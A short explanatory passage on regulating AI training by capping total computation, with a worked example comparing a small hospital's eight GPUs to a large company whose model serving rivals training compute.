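A regulator can limit total computation without identifying the program. Suppose the regulator worries about training runs that need 10²⁶ operations, and a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Such a run would take about 7,900 GPUs a full year. A small hospital with eight GPUs would need roughly a thousand years, so the regulator could give it a generous allowance without checking its kernels. The limit would be less useful for a company with tens of thousands of GPUs, because serving a popular model to customers can use as many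 operations as training a new one.
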